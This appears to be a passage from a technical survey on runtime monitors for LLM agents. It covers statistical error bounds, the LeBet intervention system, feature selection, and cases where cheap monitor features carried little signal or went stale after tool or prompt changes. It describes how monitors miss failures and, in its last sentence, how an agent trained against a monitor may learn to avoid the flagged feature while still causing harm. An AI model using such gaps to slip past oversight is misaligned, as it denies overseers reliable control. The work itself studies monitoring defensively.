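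*Partial Predicate Abstraction and Counter-Example Guided Refinement* (2017) notes that model checking is undecidable for systems with infinitely many states, so no method can always succeed. *Predicate Abstraction with Under-approximation Refinement* even gives a trivial finite program on which its own refinement loop never stops.

Agents add another difficulty, because the designer can't list in advance all the ways to break a rule. Each round may reveal another way to pay a refund. Even when no mixed groups remain among the recorded runs, other runs could still produce one, because the abstract model doesn't cover everything the agent could do.

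A statistical bound can replace that proof. If a monitor judges 300 fresh runs correctly, the designer can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%, because a monitor with a 1% error rate would judge all 300 correctly only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). This assumes that future runs come from the same source as the test runs. If the test results lead the designer to repair the monitor, the designer needs a new test set for the repaired version.

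Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, obtain a bound without setting runs aside. Their system, LeBet, decides when to intervene in a run that is likely to fail. It learns a rule in the form of alternatives, each of which requires several predicates at once, such as "the tool call failed and the agent had already tried the same action". One match isn't enough to trigger an intervention. The system keeps a score that starts at 1, and at each step it multiplies the score by

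exp(λX) / (1 − p + p·exp(λ)),

where X is 1 if the rule matches and 0 otherwise, p is the match rate to expect in a healthy run, and λ sets how strongly each match counts. With p = 0.2 and exp(λ) = 4, a match multiplies the score by 2.5 and a step without a match multiplies it by 0.625. If the threshold is 10, three matches in a row are enough, since 2.5³ ≈ 15.6. When matches occur at the expected rate of 20%, the average multiplier is exactly 1.

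Chen and colleagues prove limits on both needless interventions and missed failures, and the computer proof system Lean has checked the proofs. The limits hold only if the learned rule stays stable when individual runs change, and if new healthy and failing runs resemble the recorded runs of the same kind. A new model or an attacker could violate the second condition.

On programming tasks from SWE-bench Lite, LeBet saved 34.46% of the tokens, and the share of correct results among the agent's outputs rose from 18.33% to 21.59%. It intervened in 13.64% of the runs that didn't need it. If the runs it stopped produced no output, these figures imply that it stopped only about 30% of the failing runs. That trade-off may be acceptable for saving computing costs, but a monitor meant to prevent theft would need to catch more.

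### The smallest sufficient set

Designers have good reason to use few features, because each one can expose private data and each yes-or-no predicate can double the number of states in a predictive chain. Control engineers call this problem sensor selection, which means finding the cheapest set of sensors that still gives the controller the information it needs.

For every pair of recorded runs with different correct verdicts, a designer can list the fields that distinguish them. The goal is then to find the smallest set that contains at least one field from every list. This is the hitting-set problem, which Richard Karp showed in 1972 to be NP-complete, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently.

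The obvious shortcut is to keep adding the field that separates the most remaining pairs, but it can miss the best answer. Suppose there are six pairs:

| Field | Pairs it separates |
|---|---|
| Recipient | 1, 2, 4, 5 |
| Order number | 1, 2, 3 |
| Time | 4, 5, 6 |

The shortcut picks the recipient first, and then needs both the order number and the time to separate pairs 3 and 6. Those two fields would have been enough without the recipient.

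Kekatos and colleagues propose twelve fields for each event, and a computer can easily try all 4,096 combinations of them. But the useful feature is often a relation between fields. The payee rule, for example, depends on whether the lookup's list contains the payee's number, so a search that scores fields one at a time could discard both the list and the number.

Including relations and tests on text makes the number of candidates grow quickly. LeBet starts from 2,678 predicates, which already allow about 3.2 billion combinations of three. Chen and colleagues therefore use a local search, which repeatedly makes small changes to the rule to better separate healthy runs from failing ones. This can find a good set of predicates but doesn't prove that no smaller or better set exists.

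### A cheap feature that carried little information

A feature can be exact and fast to compute but almost useless, so its effect on errors needs to be tested. Gurram tested a monitor that took about 7 microseconds per run. It withheld the agent's answer after a second tool or validation error, or if the answer contained a number that hadn't appeared in any tool result. With GPT-4o-mini, the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%.

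Most of that improvement came from answering less often. The monitor withheld a third of the answers, and withholding the same number at random would have lowered the share to 37.1%. So only about 4 of the 23 percentage points came from choosing which answers to withhold.

Even that small advantage depended on Gurram's first scoring method, a crude comparison of words. When a program scored the answers by recomputing the tool results, 100 of the 186 answers the monitor withheld corresponded to wrong answers in a separate run without the monitor. If the 186 had been chosen at random, the expected number was 130. This gives no sign that the monitor was better than random, though it doesn't prove that it was worse, because the two runs differed partly by chance. The monitor also did no better than random on three open-weight models, where the answers were scored by the word comparison.

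One problem was the test for unsupported numbers, which reacted to list numbering and parts of dates. A more basic weakness was that the error count missed wrong tool calls that returned no error message, such as a request for the weather in the wrong city. Gurram replaced one correct argument in the first tool call with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester instead of London. Where the altered call ran without errors, the share of wrong final answers rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. The monitor's error test fired in 3.2% of the altered runs and 3.5% of the unaltered ones.

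The automata of Cho and colleagues need the same kind of comparison. The researchers measure prediction by the probability that a randomly chosen failing run gets a higher risk score than a successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Scoring runs by how well they fitted the automaton gave about 0.50. More detailed features, such as the error rate in each state and how unusual each step was, raised the result to 0.799 on programming tasks and 0.941 on telecom support tasks.

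The study also built a simple live monitor for the programming tasks. It caught 95.5% of the failing runs, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct, for an F1 score of 0.904. But 84.3% of all runs failed, so flagging every run would have scored 0.914, and the F1 score alone makes the monitor look much more useful than it was. The features did carry some information early on, with a score of 0.66 after a quarter of the run.

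### When features go stale

GPT-4o-mini made many of its errors because the surrounding software didn't tell it which parameters the tools expected. When Gurram added that information to the prompt, the errors largely disappeared, and the error test fired in only 2.7% of runs. Wrong answers were still common, so improving the prompt had removed most of the monitor's signal.

A new tool can make a feature raise false alarms or miss payments it should check. Suppose the bank replaces its lookup tool and the monitor doesn't recognize the new one. The list of known payees stays empty, so the monitor flags every payment and somebody complains within the hour. If the bank instead adds a tool for scheduled payments and nobody assigns it the type "transfer", the payee rule never applies to it, and nobody complains because the only symptom is missing alarms.

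Changing the model may matter less, at least for the order of the steps. In customer-service tasks, Cho and colleagues found that one automaton could follow the runs of four language models, which suggests that the tools and tasks shape the order more than the model does. Failure prediction transferred less well between models. A predictor trained on one model's runs scored 0.877 on that model and averaged 0.786 on the others.

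Ferrando requires a new check of sufficiency whenever someone changes which events the monitor receives or how it reduces them. A change of tools calls for the same check, because it changes which runs can occur. Keeping the labeled pairs from earlier rounds makes the check less work, since the designer can rerun them after each update to see whether the monitor still separates them. New tools also need new pairs, because the old ones don't cover payment routes added since they were recorded. Training an agent against a monitor can also make a feature a less reliable sign of harm, because the agent may learn to avoid the feature and still cause the harm.
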